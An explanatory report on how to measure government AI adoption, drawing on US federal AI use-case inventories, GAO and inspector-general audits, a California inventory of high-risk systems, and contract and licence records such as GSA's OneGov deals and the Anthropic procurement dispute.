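| All | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| All except NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| All except Energy | 2,054 | 3,271 | 59% |
| All except NASA and Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

These two agencies supplied 45% of the government-wide increase. Still, the 40% figure is somewhat suspect, because leaving out only the fastest-growing agencies is bound to lower the result. It would be just as easy to raise it by also leaving out an agency that shrank. The US Agency for International Development listed 137 uses in 2024 and had almost ceased to exist by the end of 2025. If it had no entries left in the 2025 file, excluding it along with NASA and Energy could put growth back up to 50%.

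The best single figure for growth is probably 51%, which leaves out NASA but includes Energy. NASA has said that its increase came from reporting, while the case for leaving out Energy is circumstantial. Even the 51% measures growth in reported uses. Other agencies worked under the same new research rule as NASA, and nobody has published an estimate of how many of the uses they added were old.

A cleaner comparison uses only agencies that appear in both years. Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025. Since there were 41 agencies in each year, at least nine from the 2024 list must have dropped out, so the two totals describe different groups. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) followed the same 11 agencies from 2023 to 2024 and found that their uses rose 94%, from 571 to 1,110. The government-wide inventory tripled over the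 same period, from 710 to 2,133. GAO's agencies may not be typical, but the difference suggests how much a changing list of agencies can add to the total. Within GAO's group, generative AI uses rose from 32 to 282, so growth was uneven across types of AI.

### Large and small agencies

Brookings divided agencies into large ones with more than 15,000 employees, midsize ones with 1,000 to 14,999, and small ones. The 13 large agencies accounted for 69% of reported uses in 2024 and 76% in 2025. The average number of uses per agency rose from 114 to 211 at large agencies, from 32 to 48 at midsize ones, and from four to five at small ones. Brookings concluded that large agencies are expanding their use of AI more aggressively.

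Most of that widening gap disappears without NASA and Energy. Both must be in the large group, because Brookings also found that five large agencies supplied more than half of all uses, and no five could reach that share in 2025 without these two. With both removed from each year's figures, the large agencies' share barely changes, from about 68% in 2024 to between 69% and 70% in 2025. The average for the remaining 11 large agencies rises from about 126 uses to 180, or 43%, which is close to the growth among midsize agencies.

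Large agencies hold most of the entries partly because they have most of the staff. The 11 small agencies together reported 60 uses and have fewer than 11,000 employees, or more than five uses per 1,000 employees. Veterans Affairs, with 367 uses and about 445,000 civilian employees, lists fewer than one per 1,000. The comparison is rough because one entry can describe a tool for three people or for an entire department. Still, the concentration of entries in large agencies is poor evidence that small agencies are behind.

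The number of participating agencies is a better sign that reporting has spread. In 2023 the combined inventory included only 21 agencies, none of them small.

### Questions that came and went

OMB's public file had 10 columns in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. Das and colleagues matched the columns by meaning and found only eight pieces of information that appear in all three years, mostly basic facts such as the name, agency and stage of development. For anything else, an analyst usually has at most two years of data.

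For 2025, OMB removed several of the 2024 inventory's questions about how agencies run their AI. One was whether documentation, such as performance figures and the intended use, was available for review. Agencies reported complete documentation for only 17% of entries and none for 16%. Another was whether the AI could act without direct human involvement in ways that might significantly affect rights or safety, and more than 60% of the answers were "no". Four more covered computing resources, including how long staff had waited for basic tools. Analysts can no longer use the inventory to find out whether the share of AI that acts alone is rising, even as agencies buy software designed to act alone.

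OMB also added questions, including whether operators of high-impact AI have had suitable training and whether the system has a fail-safe. Changes in format also affected the answers. In 2023 agencies described their AI techniques in their own words, and 44% of entries named a technique. OMB dropped the question in 2024 and brought it back in 2025 with a fixed list of answers, and 99% of entries named one. The new answers are easier to count but less informative, because an agency that once wrote "convolutional neural network", a particular design for analysing images, now picks "computer vision".

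Before plotting any trend, an analyst should compare the wording, available options and eligibility rules for each year. The chart should mark any change in these, because it will otherwise look like a change in what agencies do.

### Answers that appeared and vanished

Two departments account for most of the changes in answers, even when the question stayed the same. Das and colleagues looked only at linked uses for which agencies had to answer the question in both years. They counted a change from blank to answered as a gain and the reverse as a loss.

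| Question | Uses compared | Gains | Gains at Justice | Losses | Losses at Veterans Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the use have a security authorisation? | 548 | 110 | 105 | 89 | 84 |
| Does it involve personal information? | 485 | 102 | 100 | 90 | 76 |
| What data did the agency use to train or test it? | 548 | 140 | 105 | 46 | 34 |

The overall figures can completely hide changes within agencies. Of all the entries that required an answer on security authorisation, 46.2% had one in 2024 and 46.0% in 2025, even though Justice went from answering for none of its linked uses to answering for all of them, and Veterans Affairs did roughly the reverse. The Interior Department kept answering, but its answers went from 75% "yes" to 88% "no", and 52 linked uses switched from one to the other. The department might have lost dozens of authorisations, but it more likely read the question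 differently, because an authorisation often covers a larger system and not the AI inside it.

The same problem affects the share of entries involving personal information, which rose from 14.5% to 22.8%. This may not mean that federal AI is handling more personal data, because some of the increase could come from changes in how Justice filled in the inventory. Justice left the question blank for every entry that had to answer it in 2024 and for none in 2025.

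In its 2024 inventory, Veterans Affairs described in detail the data behind a medical model called the Care Assessment Needs Score, including diagnoses, laboratory results, medicines and social history. It listed race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age and socioeconomic status among the factors the model uses. In the 2025 entry, the department left the questions on data, demographic factors and personal information blank. Nothing in the inventory indicates that the model had changed. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the department might still be taking the same care without publishing it, but that the missing detail gave her much less confidence.

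Das and colleagues compare the inventory to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped clean and written over. It therefore makes sense to keep every year's file and treat an older answer as the last known one, labelled with its date. It also helps to recalculate any trend without Justice and Veterans Affairs. If the trend disappears, it came from a change in how one or two departments fill in forms. Reclassification complicates this further, because an agency that decides a use is no longer high-impact does not have to answer the questions about safeguards.

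### Commercial products in a separate file

In 2024 OMB had agencies mark each entry that fell under one of 19 common commercial tasks, such as summarising a long report. For 2025 it moved such uses to a separate file, in which each agency answers yes or no for each of 20 tasks. High-impact uses still need their own full entry, even when the software is an ordinary commercial product.

The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39% in 2024 (16 of 41) to 87% in 2025 (39 of 45), but Das and colleagues warn that part of the rise probably comes from the new format. In 2024 an agency counted only if someone had written a complete entry for the task, whereas in 2025 it needed only to type "Y". Some of the increase is surely real, given how quickly offices have taken up chatbots.

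Moving these uses to the other file also lowers the main total. Suppose ten offices in one agency each had an entry in 2024 for summarising reports with the same chatbot. In 2025 the agency could replace all ten entries with one "Y" in the other file. Its count of individual uses would fall by ten, even if every office used the chatbot more than before. The growth figures for the main inventory may therefore understate the spread of everyday tools, while NASA's research entries push the figures up.

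The version of the form that OSHRC completed has space only for the yes or no answer, the product's name and a rough number of licences or users. It has no column for the stage of development, so a trial looks the same as a permanent tool. It also does not cover what data staff enter, who checks the output or how often anyone uses the product.

Microsoft Copilot is the clearest example of a product that appears in both files. Das and colleagues found that 37 of the 45 agencies named it in the commercial file, which makes it one of the most widespread AI products in the federal government. Government Executive also counted 102 individual uses in the main inventory that involve a version of Copilot. Anyone studying the product needs both files, but the two numbers cannot be added because the first is a count of agencies and the second a count of uses.

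## Testing whether an inventory is complete and accurate

The counts so far are based on agencies' entries, which have not been checked. To test an inventory, an auditor has to check that each entry accurately describes a tool the agency actually runs, and that each tool the agency runs has an entry. If an agency runs a hundred tools and lists ten of them accurately, every entry is correct, but the inventory covers only 10% of the tools.

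### The two tests

| | From list to agency | From agency to list |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does each listed use exist, is it AI, and is the entry right? | Does each AI use found at the agency have an entry? |
| Starting point | The full internal inventory, including entries withheld from the public | Records kept separately from the inventory, such as contracts, security files and privacy assessments, plus staff interviews |
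| Evidence | A demonstration, technical documents, an interview with whoever runs the tool | Proof that the system uses AI and was in use or planned when the agency compiled its list |
| Errors it finds | False, outdated or mislabelled entries | Missing uses |

Before calling a missing use an omission, the auditor also has to check that no exemption covered it that year.

Sampling is easier from list to agency, because the list contains everything the auditor needs to sample. Suppose an agency lists 400 uses. The auditor picks 60 at random and finds that six are wrong, perhaps because two are not AI and four ended years ago. The estimated error rate is 10%, or 40 entries in the whole list. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 21%, so the list could contain anywhere from 15 to 82 bad entries. Even if all 60 were correct, the true error rate could be as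 high as 5%. (Dividing three by the sample size gives a good approximation of this upper limit.)

No complete list of an agency's AI exists, so an auditor looking for systems missing from the inventory has to sample from a substitute, such as the agency's software records. Suppose the auditor draws 150 systems at random from those records and finds that 20 use AI, of which 14 are in the inventory. The inventory's estimated coverage is then 70%, with a confidence interval from 46% to 88%. This estimate leaves out AI that doesn't appear in the software records, such as a chatbot that staff use without telling the IT office.

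These calculations only work if the auditor chooses entries at random. Auditors often choose by judgement instead. For the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), inspectors picked eight of the Agriculture Department's 82 operational uses because their descriptions suggested high-impact AI, and found that the department had not performed or documented the required reviews. Choosing by judgement is a sensible way to look for serious faults, but it cannot give an error rate for all 82. An auditor who wants both can check every entry that looks high-impact, take a random sample of the rest and report the two results separately.

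### Entries that are wrong

The broadest US check is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023), which compared the 2022 inventories of large civilian agencies with the official instructions. Of the 23 agencies reviewed, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five gave complete information for every use. The other 15 had incomplete or inaccurate entries, and two inventories included uses that the agencies later decided were not AI. GAO counted 516 planned uses and 228 in production, but the stage of development was unknown for 346, and another 151 had labels such as "exploratory" that were not among the official options.

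These results mostly show how well agencies filled in the form, so an inventory could fail because of a few blank fields or pass with half of the agency's AI missing.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, 15 of them about correcting an inventory. In April 2026 its website still listed 31 as open, including all 15 on inventories, and four as implemented. Some agencies may have done more than this suggests, because the latest progress note dates from August 2024. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had given GAO their 2023 inventories, but these still had gaps, and Transportation had sent one prepared using an earlier year's instructions. In testimony to Congress about AI at Veterans Affairs, GAO again listed that department's inventory recommendation as not implemented.

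An inventory entry can be fully completed and still describe something that is not AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed only two cybersecurity uses, and when auditors asked about them, officials said that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before listing them but acknowledged that it did not check whether they were AI. Two entries from one field are too few to show how accurate the rest of the inventory is.

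Homeland Security responded to GAO's recommendation with new guidance in October 2024. An inventory manager in each part of the department is now responsible for accuracy and must consult people who know the technology before adding an AI use to the inventory. GAO cited the guidance when it closed the recommendation, but did not cite a new check of the entries.

GAO audited AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) from April 2024 to March 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on the IRS's internal inventory, which listed 126 active uses in June 2025. Of these, 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt research projects, so the public could have seen 61 at most. GAO (2026) released details of 57 uses in a supplement.

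GAO found at least one fault in 62 entries of the internal inventory, or 40% to 50% of the list, depending on whether paused and retired uses count. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and nearly 10% had no status or stage of development. GAO and the IRS also disagreed about what counts as one use. The IRS had built a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later used it to select returns for ordinary audits. GAO thought separate entries would be more appropriate, while IRS officials defended a single entry because the uses had similar goals. GAO has the better argument for oversight, since the same model can be high-impact in one office and not in another.

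Operational dates can also be misleading. The Small Business Administration (SBA) gave 2025 operational dates for all seven uses in its first public inventory, published in March 2026. According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, officials said all seven were still in early development and had no end users. A count of deployed AI based on those dates would have wrongly included all seven.

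### Uses that are missing

At the IRS, GAO also looked for AI missing from the inventory. Auditors reviewed documents for signs of AI and interviewed the officials responsible for uses that appeared to be missing. They found that the inventory omitted the AI, including biometric identification, that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. It also omitted several contracted tools that criminal investigators used to gather online information for cases.

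The investigators' office said it planned to add seven uses to the internal inventory. If all seven were active in June 2025, the inventory covered at most 126 of 133 uses, or 95%. True coverage was probably lower, because the IRS had not searched its existing contracts for AI. GAO did not draw a random sample, so its findings can't be used to estimate how much lower.

GAO also used start dates to measure omissions. The IRS reported ten uses in its first public list, in August 2022, but another 43 that began earlier did not appear in its internal inventory until 2023 or later. The first list therefore covered no more than about a fifth of the AI projects under way, though some of the others may have been exempt. One tool, for spotting possible insider threats, was in development for more than two and a half years before the IRS listed it.

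Outsiders can run a weaker version of this test on the public files. If a use first appears in the 2025 inventory with an operational date in 2022, the agency either left it out in 2024, had an exemption, or listed it under another name. The analyst can then ask the agency which explanation applies.

The Agriculture Department had no independent way to check for AI uses missing from its inventory. It asked staff once a year to report their own uses, and its inspector general concluded that nobody could verify that the resulting inventory was complete and accurate. The inspector general still marked the department as compliant with the duty to publish an inventory every year, since that duty only requires publication.

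They also found that 73 of the 82 operational uses went into operation without security authorisation and did not appear in the department's security system. An auditor who searched that system for AI would have found at most nine of the 82 uses the department already knew about. If the system records unlisted uses at the same rate, the search would miss almost nine in ten of them.

General IT records can also have gaps. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General (2026) found incomplete and outdated records in the Justice Department's inventory of information systems, although most of the faults were minor. An auditor looking for AI missing from an inventory should therefore use more than one source and record which source led to each discovery.

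Many agencies have not explained how they would find all their AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*, a Stanford study by Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025), examined the 42 compliance plans that agencies had published by October 2024. Thirty-one agencies described how they would collect AI uses from their offices, but only 23 explained how the inventory would be comprehensive, and 21 described steps to make the information in it complete. Only 15 had procedures for uses that might qualify for exclusion, so an auditor at most of the other agencies would struggle to tell whether a missing use was exempt or had been overlooked.

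This was still an improvement. A Stanford assessment in 2022 had called agencies' implementation of the early AI rules "weak and inconsistent", and earlier research had found substantial gaps in what inventories covered. But Wang and colleagues could assess only agencies' public promises. Some of the chief AI officers they interviewed also raised concerns that pointed to "compliance theater", in which agencies follow the rules on paper without much real leadership.

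### When an agency reports no AI

Besides the 42 plans, Wang and colleagues found 13 written statements from agencies saying they did not currently plan to use AI covered by the rules. These statements give an auditor no entries to check, so the only useful test is to look for AI at the agency.

An agency can wrongly report that it uses no AI without meaning to mislead. Officials at the Small Business Administration (SBA) believed that it had no publicly reportable AI from 2021 to 2023, but in 2021 it had adopted a machine-learning tool to prevent fraud in pandemic loan programmes. They told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that they had missed the tool because they had not asked about AI outside the chief information officer's office. The SBA was presumably one of the three agencies that reported no AI in GAO's 2023 review. GAO missed the problem because it checked the quality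 of entries and the SBA had none, and it addressed none of its 15 recommendations on inventories to the SBA.

In 2024 the SBA introduced a form for collecting AI uses from across the agency and compiled an internal list of 21. It promised on its website to publish an inventory by December, but did not. Officials later could not tell GAO why, or whether they had sent the list to OMB, because the staff responsible had left and nobody had documented the decisions. The agency published its first inventory on 12 March 2026, six weeks after that year's deadline.

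In September, the SBA's inspector general drew attention to a pilot, missing from the inventory, for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Bracken links it to a $300,000 contract that the agency signed with the software company Palantir in January 2026. If that is the same project, it may have started too late for the 2025 list. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers did not, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency agreed to six recommendations, including one to create and follow a process for collecting AI uses across the agency. It had previously told GAO that it already had such a process.

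A 2023 California law requires a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems", which assist or replace human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) describes a survey of 204 state bodies. Of the 198 that replied, none reported a high-risk system. The 97% response rate does not show that their answers were correct.

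CalMatters (2025) quickly found two reasons to doubt that the inventory was complete. The corrections department was using software called COMPAS to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. At the end of 2020, the employment department had paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people after using fraud scores from Thomson Reuters, and about 600,000 of those claims later proved legitimate. The employment department would not say whether it still used the software, so this was weaker evidence than COMPAS of an omission during the reporting period. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters, "I only know what they report back up to us."

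Legislative staff had also estimated that assessing similar systems across the state government would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with the state having no such systems, though Porat suggested that they might reflect systems agencies were considering for the future.

The next inventory largely confirmed these doubts. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) lists six systems in use:

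- COMPAS, a second tool for scoring prisoners' risk, and a system that recommends responses to parole violations
- Software that flags possible cheating in university exams, and software that detects AI-written student work
- The Thomson Reuters tool for detecting unemployment fraud

It also lists one system in development and one discontinued trial. According to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), the corrections department had used COMPAS for at least a decade. State regulations require the department to use COMPAS and the other risk score, so checking those regulations could have disproved the first return.

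The technology department attributed the new entries to closer questioning, but the procedure it describes mainly checks systems that agencies have already reported. Officials asked whether the automated features were switched on, whether the system materially affected people, and in what areas of life. They also asked whether staff acted directly on a simple output or used it as part of a wider review. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. The California Science Center had good evidence for withdrawing its system, since its operations managers confirmed that the automated features were disabled.

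Such questions can help remove wrong entries, but they cannot reveal missing ones. In the second survey, 175 agencies responded, and only ten ever reported a high-risk system. The technology department describes no interviews with the other 165, so it appears to have relied on their word that they had none, as it did the year before.

KPBS noted that the second inventory also leaves out Poppy, an AI assistant for state employees, and the state university's version of ChatGPT. These omissions may not be errors, because the law covers only high-risk systems. An agency can truthfully report no high-risk systems even if thousands of its staff use a chatbot.

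Random sampling is a poor way to test an empty return. Suppose an agency has 300 software systems and three of them use AI. An auditor who checks 30 at random has a 73% chance of missing all three. It is better to search where AI is most likely:

1. Ask which definition the agency applied and which offices it consulted. At the SBA, the second question alone would have exposed the problem.
2. List the agency's decisions that similar agencies make with the help of AI, such as detecting fraud or screening job applicants. Interview the staff who make them, and ask about scores, rankings and automatic flags, because they may not think of their software as AI.
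3. Search regulations, past audits, contracts and privacy notices for the names of known products.
4. For any system that turns up, check that it was in use or planned during the reporting period and that it meets the definition.

If an agency reports that it uses no AI, one confirmed system is enough to disprove that. An auditor who finds no AI systems can report only that none turned up in the places searched.

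### How agencies explain the errors

Officials often blame changing definitions for problems with their inventories. The Treasury Department, which includes the IRS, complained in its compliance plan that definitions of AI systems and acceptable uses kept changing. IRS officials called the definition of AI a "moving target". Their complaint is reasonable, since the inventory rules required agencies to list every regression model, however simple, in 2023 but not in 2024.

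The state law's wording may also have contributed to California's empty return. The law lists six areas that a high-risk decision might affect, including housing and credit, but not unemployment benefits. These are only examples, though, so the employment department could have added "unemployment insurance" as its own category the first time, as it did in 2026.

Other omissions came from confusion about who had to report. Officials responsible for the missing IRS tools knew about the agency's AI rules but did not realise they applied to contracted AI. For ID.me, officials said they did not know the contractor was using AI. Criminal investigators said OMB's 2024 instructions were unclear about commercial tools, and that they might have left out some uses to avoid revealing them outside law enforcement. GAO suggested listing such uses in general terms and keeping the details in a separate inventory.

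Staff shortages are a more recent explanation. The IRS research unit lost 63 employees who had worked full- or part-time on AI. In early 2025 the agency suspended its quality reviews, and by May it was accepting entries with little more than a name, a contact and a business unit. Officials said they preferred a partial entry to none. That is reasonable when staff are scarce, because an auditor can start from even a name and a contact.

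Most of the large omissions seem to have happened because nobody asked the right office or contractor. The cuts of 2025 cannot explain why 43 projects that began before August 2022 were missing from the first IRS lists, and a changing definition of AI does not easily explain the omission of biometric identity checks.

The Agriculture Department has promised its inspector general that by 30 June 2026 it will have a checklist for all IT purchases, to identify any AI and confirm that it has an inventory entry. The checklist should catch new products, but it would miss free tools and AI that a vendor adds to software the department already owns. To find these vendor additions, the department has promised to set up a separate process for reviewing authorised systems by the end of 2026.

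## Using contract, spending and licence records

Agencies buy much of their AI, and most purchases leave a record that the AI office did not write. Brookings found that contractors were involved in around 63% of the 2025 uses with a known origin, either alone or alongside agency staff. Among deployed uses, the share was 72%. These figures are based on a little over 1,600 of the 3,611 entries.

Contract records can therefore reveal AI that an inventory omits, but even a perfect search would miss some. Agency staff built the other 28% of deployed uses on their own. Some of those tools may run on a model or cloud service that the agency bought, but the purchase record may not mention the tool.

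Contractors and agency staff had roughly equal shares of the uses not yet deployed. Brookings suggested that newer projects may rely more on agency staff, or that staff may be able to build prototypes but need vendors to put them into operation. The inventory is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Das and colleagues found that the share of uses built jointly by staff and contractors rose from 11.7% in 2024 to 26.1% in 2025. But OMB had reworded the options, and agencies left far fewer answers blank, so this is poor evidence that joint work more than doubled.

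### What a contract record contains

US agencies report most contract awards to a federal database, and anyone can search them on SAM.gov or USAspending.gov. The most useful fields are these:

| Field | How it helps | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Contract number | Connects an order to later changes and to other documents | One AI system can involve several contracts |
| Vendor | Finds purchases from known AI companies | The vendor may be a reseller |
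| Description | Allows keyword searches | Contracting staff write it, often in a few words |
| Product code | Narrows the search to software or IT services | The same code can cover a chatbot and a payroll package |
| Amount obligated | Shows how much the agency has committed | The agency may later cancel some of it |
| Potential value | Shows the most the agency could spend | Actual orders may come to far less |

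Some purchases never appear in contract records. Agencies generally do not have to report individual purchases below the "micro-purchase" threshold, which rose to $15,000 in October 2025. Some agencies also use "other transaction agreements", which fall outside the normal purchasing regulations, to develop more advanced AI. A search limited to ordinary contracts can miss these agreements. Defense contracts appear after a 90-day delay.

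### Searching for AI

A reasonable search has four stages:

1. Search the descriptions for general terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "chatbot". Since September 2026 the list has needed "Super Intelligence" and "SI" too, though "SI" also commonly stands for systems integration.
2. Search the product codes for software, cloud services and research, to find purchases with vague descriptions.
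3. Search for the names of AI companies and products, and for products again under the names of resellers.
4. Combine the results, group each contract with its later changes, and read every record to decide whether the agency really bought AI.

Precision and recall measure how well a search works. Precision is the share of records found that really are AI purchases. Recall is the share of all AI purchases that the search finds.

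Suppose an agency has 1,000 contract records, and somebody with a great deal of patience has read them all. They found 40 AI purchases worth $50 million. Three keyword searches of the same records might produce these results:

| Search terms | Records found | AI purchases found | Precision | Recall | Value before checking | Value after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Artificial intelligence" | 20 | 16 | 80% | 40% | $22m | $20m |
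| The above, plus "AI", "machine learning" and "chatbot" | 50 | 28 | 56% | 70% | $45m | $32m |
| All of the above, plus vendor and product names | 120 | 36 | 30% | 90% | $130m | $44m |

The total before checking varies almost sixfold with the choice of keywords. At an agriculture agency, the second search might pick up bird flu contracts, because vets also abbreviate avian influenza to "AI". The third might add ordinary Microsoft licences. The second search comes closest to the true $50 million before checking, but only because its errors happen to largely offset each other. It includes $13 million of unrelated contracts and misses $18 million of AI contracts.

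Reading the records removes the false matches, but it can't find purchases the search missed. A keyword search might also miss ID.me, the contractor whose AI the IRS left out of its inventory. GSA's *OneGov IT* catalogue describes the company's product as identity verification, sign-in and video checks, without using the word "AI".

Nobody outside this hypothetical agency knows the true number of AI purchases, so the analyst has to estimate recall by checking how many contracts already known to involve AI the search finds. If it finds 15 out of 25, recall is about 60%. This estimate is probably too high, because purchases that people already recognise as AI are more likely to have "AI" in the description.

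### The missing contract numbers

The 2024 inventory was a good source of known AI contracts because OMB asked for contract numbers. An analyst could trace an AI use to its contract, see how much the agency had committed and check whether the contract was still running. For 2025, OMB asked only for vendor names.

A vendor name is much less useful than a contract number. "Microsoft" could match dozens of orders at a large department, or none if the agency bought through a reseller. A partial fix is to take the contract number from a 2024 entry and apply it to the same use in 2025, using links like the 1,332 that Das and colleagues made. This will become less useful every year as old contracts end, and it doesn't work for uses that first appeared in 2025.

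Even GAO, which can demand documents, needed officials' help to match AI uses with contracts. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), its auditors started with public inventories and news reports, then asked officials whether each civilian use had an associated contract. Agency leaders suggested one recent use that was not in the public inventory. For Defense, the auditors worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities.

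GAO chose 13 acquisitions at four agencies and found that they involved 44 contracts and agreements, or more than three each on average. The sample was not representative, so that ratio may not hold elsewhere, but it is a good reason not to treat a count of contracts as a count of AI systems. Some agencies also bought AI as a service, in which the vendor supplies the output on an ongoing basis. The contract description might mention only the output, not the AI.

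GAO found that Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from buying AI, such as which terms on testing or data rights to put in a contract. OMB wants agencies to share these lessons through an online repository that GSA develops. Officials said they were not prepared to do so because their policies did not require them to collect the lessons. All four agencies agreed with GAO's recommendation to change those policies.

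### How spending misleads

The largest errors come from framework contracts, which set terms for future orders before an agency knows how much it will need. Suppose an agency signs framework contracts with five companies under a shared ceiling of $500 million, then orders $12 million of work. An analyst who adds up the ceiling in all five records gets $2.5 billion, about 200 times the value of the orders. It is better to add up the amounts obligated on individual orders instead.

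When software bundles AI with other features, counting the full price as AI spending gives too high a figure, and counting none of it gives too low a figure. GSA's catalogue, for example, includes an Adobe package that combines document editing, electronic signatures and AI tools at a single discount. If a vendor adds an AI feature to software an agency already owns, spending may not change. GSA now warns buyers that they might already have AI in their existing tools.

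When an agency buys through a reseller, the vendor field in the contract record names the reseller instead of the company that made the product. Carahsoft, a large government reseller, was the only seller of the $1 Claude offer described below. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) identified two orders for Claude that the Federal Communications Commission placed with Carahsoft in May and July 2026. A search for "Anthropic" in the vendor field would have missed both. GSA says it wants to move more of its deals to direct contracts with manufacturers, which would make such purchases easier to find.

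Agencies can also let their contractors order software on GSA's terms, in which case the buyer in the record may not be the agency.

Free pilots and donated tools may leave no spending record. Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed employees of seven US cities and found that cities often acquired AI outside the conventional purchasing process. This makes AI use harder to count and also weakens safeguards, because a city has its best chance to demand test results or refuse a vendor's terms during a formal purchase.

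### OneGov's near-free licences

OneGov is a GSA programme that negotiates software prices for the whole federal government. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year (Washington Technology, *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year*, 2025). GSA (2025) announced a $1 price for Claude the same month. Other companies undercut them, and Microsoft offered Copilot free for the first year.

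Two of these deals have since changed completely. GSA's *Buy SI* page gave these terms on 25 November 2026:

| Product | Earlier price | Current price | Valid until |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 | 50% off usage | December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | 40% off usage | January 2029 |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency | February 2027 |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 |
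| Grok | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 |

The end dates change often. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) gave 15 November as the end of the Gemini offer, but within a month GSA had extended it to February.

The old prices did not show how many users there were, and a $1 order was so far below the reporting threshold that it might not appear in the public records. Will reports that OpenAI counted over 1 million government employees with access before the new deal, and that it is now waiving a licence fee of $15 per user per month. At that rate, a million licences would cost $180 million a year.

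Sources disagree on whether the old price was per user or per agency. GSA's catalogue listed ChatGPT at $1 per user, while Washington Technology and Will reported $1 per agency. For Claude, FedScoop wrote "$1 per user", but Carahsoft's own sheet gives a price per organisation. An agency of 50,000 people would pay either $1 or $50,000, depending on the unit. The seller's sheet is the better evidence for Claude, but anyone using these prices to estimate the number of licences should check the order.

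GSA's savings figures don't measure adoption either. GSA (2026) credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and expanding access for roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 in savings per employee. GSA presumably calculated the savings by subtracting the discounted price from the normal one, which would give the same figure no matter how many employees used the tools.

The new deals charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so bills now depend on use. But a spending trend that spans the switch doesn't show how use changed. An agency that paid $1 for its last year of ChatGPT and $200,000 for its first month on the new terms might not have changed its use.

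Agencies can also access several companies' models through USAi, GSA's shared AI platform. GSA now charges them a fee plus the cost of use. An agency that uses USAi pays GSA, so a search of the agency's contracts for OpenAI or Google would probably miss this use.

### The order to remove Anthropic's products

A dispute over Anthropic, which makes Claude, shows how far official permission to buy a product can differ from its use. Government Executive reported that Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. On 27 February 2026, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi and from its main purchasing catalogue.

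A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products (GSA, 2026). An analyst who checked the catalogue in early March would have found no Anthropic products, but could not have told from this whether anyone had stopped using the ones they already had.

Claude appears 25 times in OMB's combined inventory file, mostly in entries from the State Department and Health and Human Services (HHS). Agencies had been due to submit those entries in December, two months before the order, so the inventory also can't show whether they obeyed the ban.

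FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) reports that the Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, began moving its staff chatbot, Elsa, from Claude to Google's Gemini after the ban. A record that lists only "Elsa" would not show the switch, because the model behind the chatbot can change while its name stays the same. The court's decision to lift the ban doesn't show that Elsa went back to Claude.

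The mismatch was reversed at the Pentagon, which had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that shuts the company out of military contracts. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was nevertheless reportedly using Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported in June that parts of the agency had lost access, so they must have had it before. Because the NSA does not file a public inventory, journalists were the main public source on its use of the model.

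On 27 August, district judge Rita Lin ruled against the government in the dispute, citing its use of Mythos as a reason to doubt that its security concerns were sincere. But the Pentagon had made a second designation under a different law, and an appeals court upheld that one on 25 September, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. The dispute was still in court in late October.

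Civilian agencies can buy Claude again, and some want to. In October HHS said it intended to give Anthropic a contract without competition, to continue "the existing Claude deployment" while it prepared a wider competition. The department had offered Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025 and argued that no other product could meet its needs.

Renewing a contract is usually better evidence of use than signing the first one, because the agency has had time to find out whether staff want the product. But renewal can also result from inertia. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that HHS appeared to admit in its notice that it depends on Claude, and she suspected that the department simply wanted to avoid switching. Neither explanation shows how many HHS employees use Claude.

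### Purchasing notices where no inventory exists

For governments that publish no list of their AI uses, purchasing notices may be the best evidence available. Reuters journalists who examined the Chinese military's tenders in 2025, for example, found about a dozen that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival from Alibaba.

Those tenders are good evidence that military buyers wanted DeepSeek, but not that they received a working system or used it. They are also a poor basis for estimating total use, because DeepSeek's models are free to download and a unit with its own computers and engineers could install one without issuing a tender. Even when a tender names DeepSeek, the money may be for hardware or installation, in which case the tender's value would be a weak measure of how much the buyer relies on the model.

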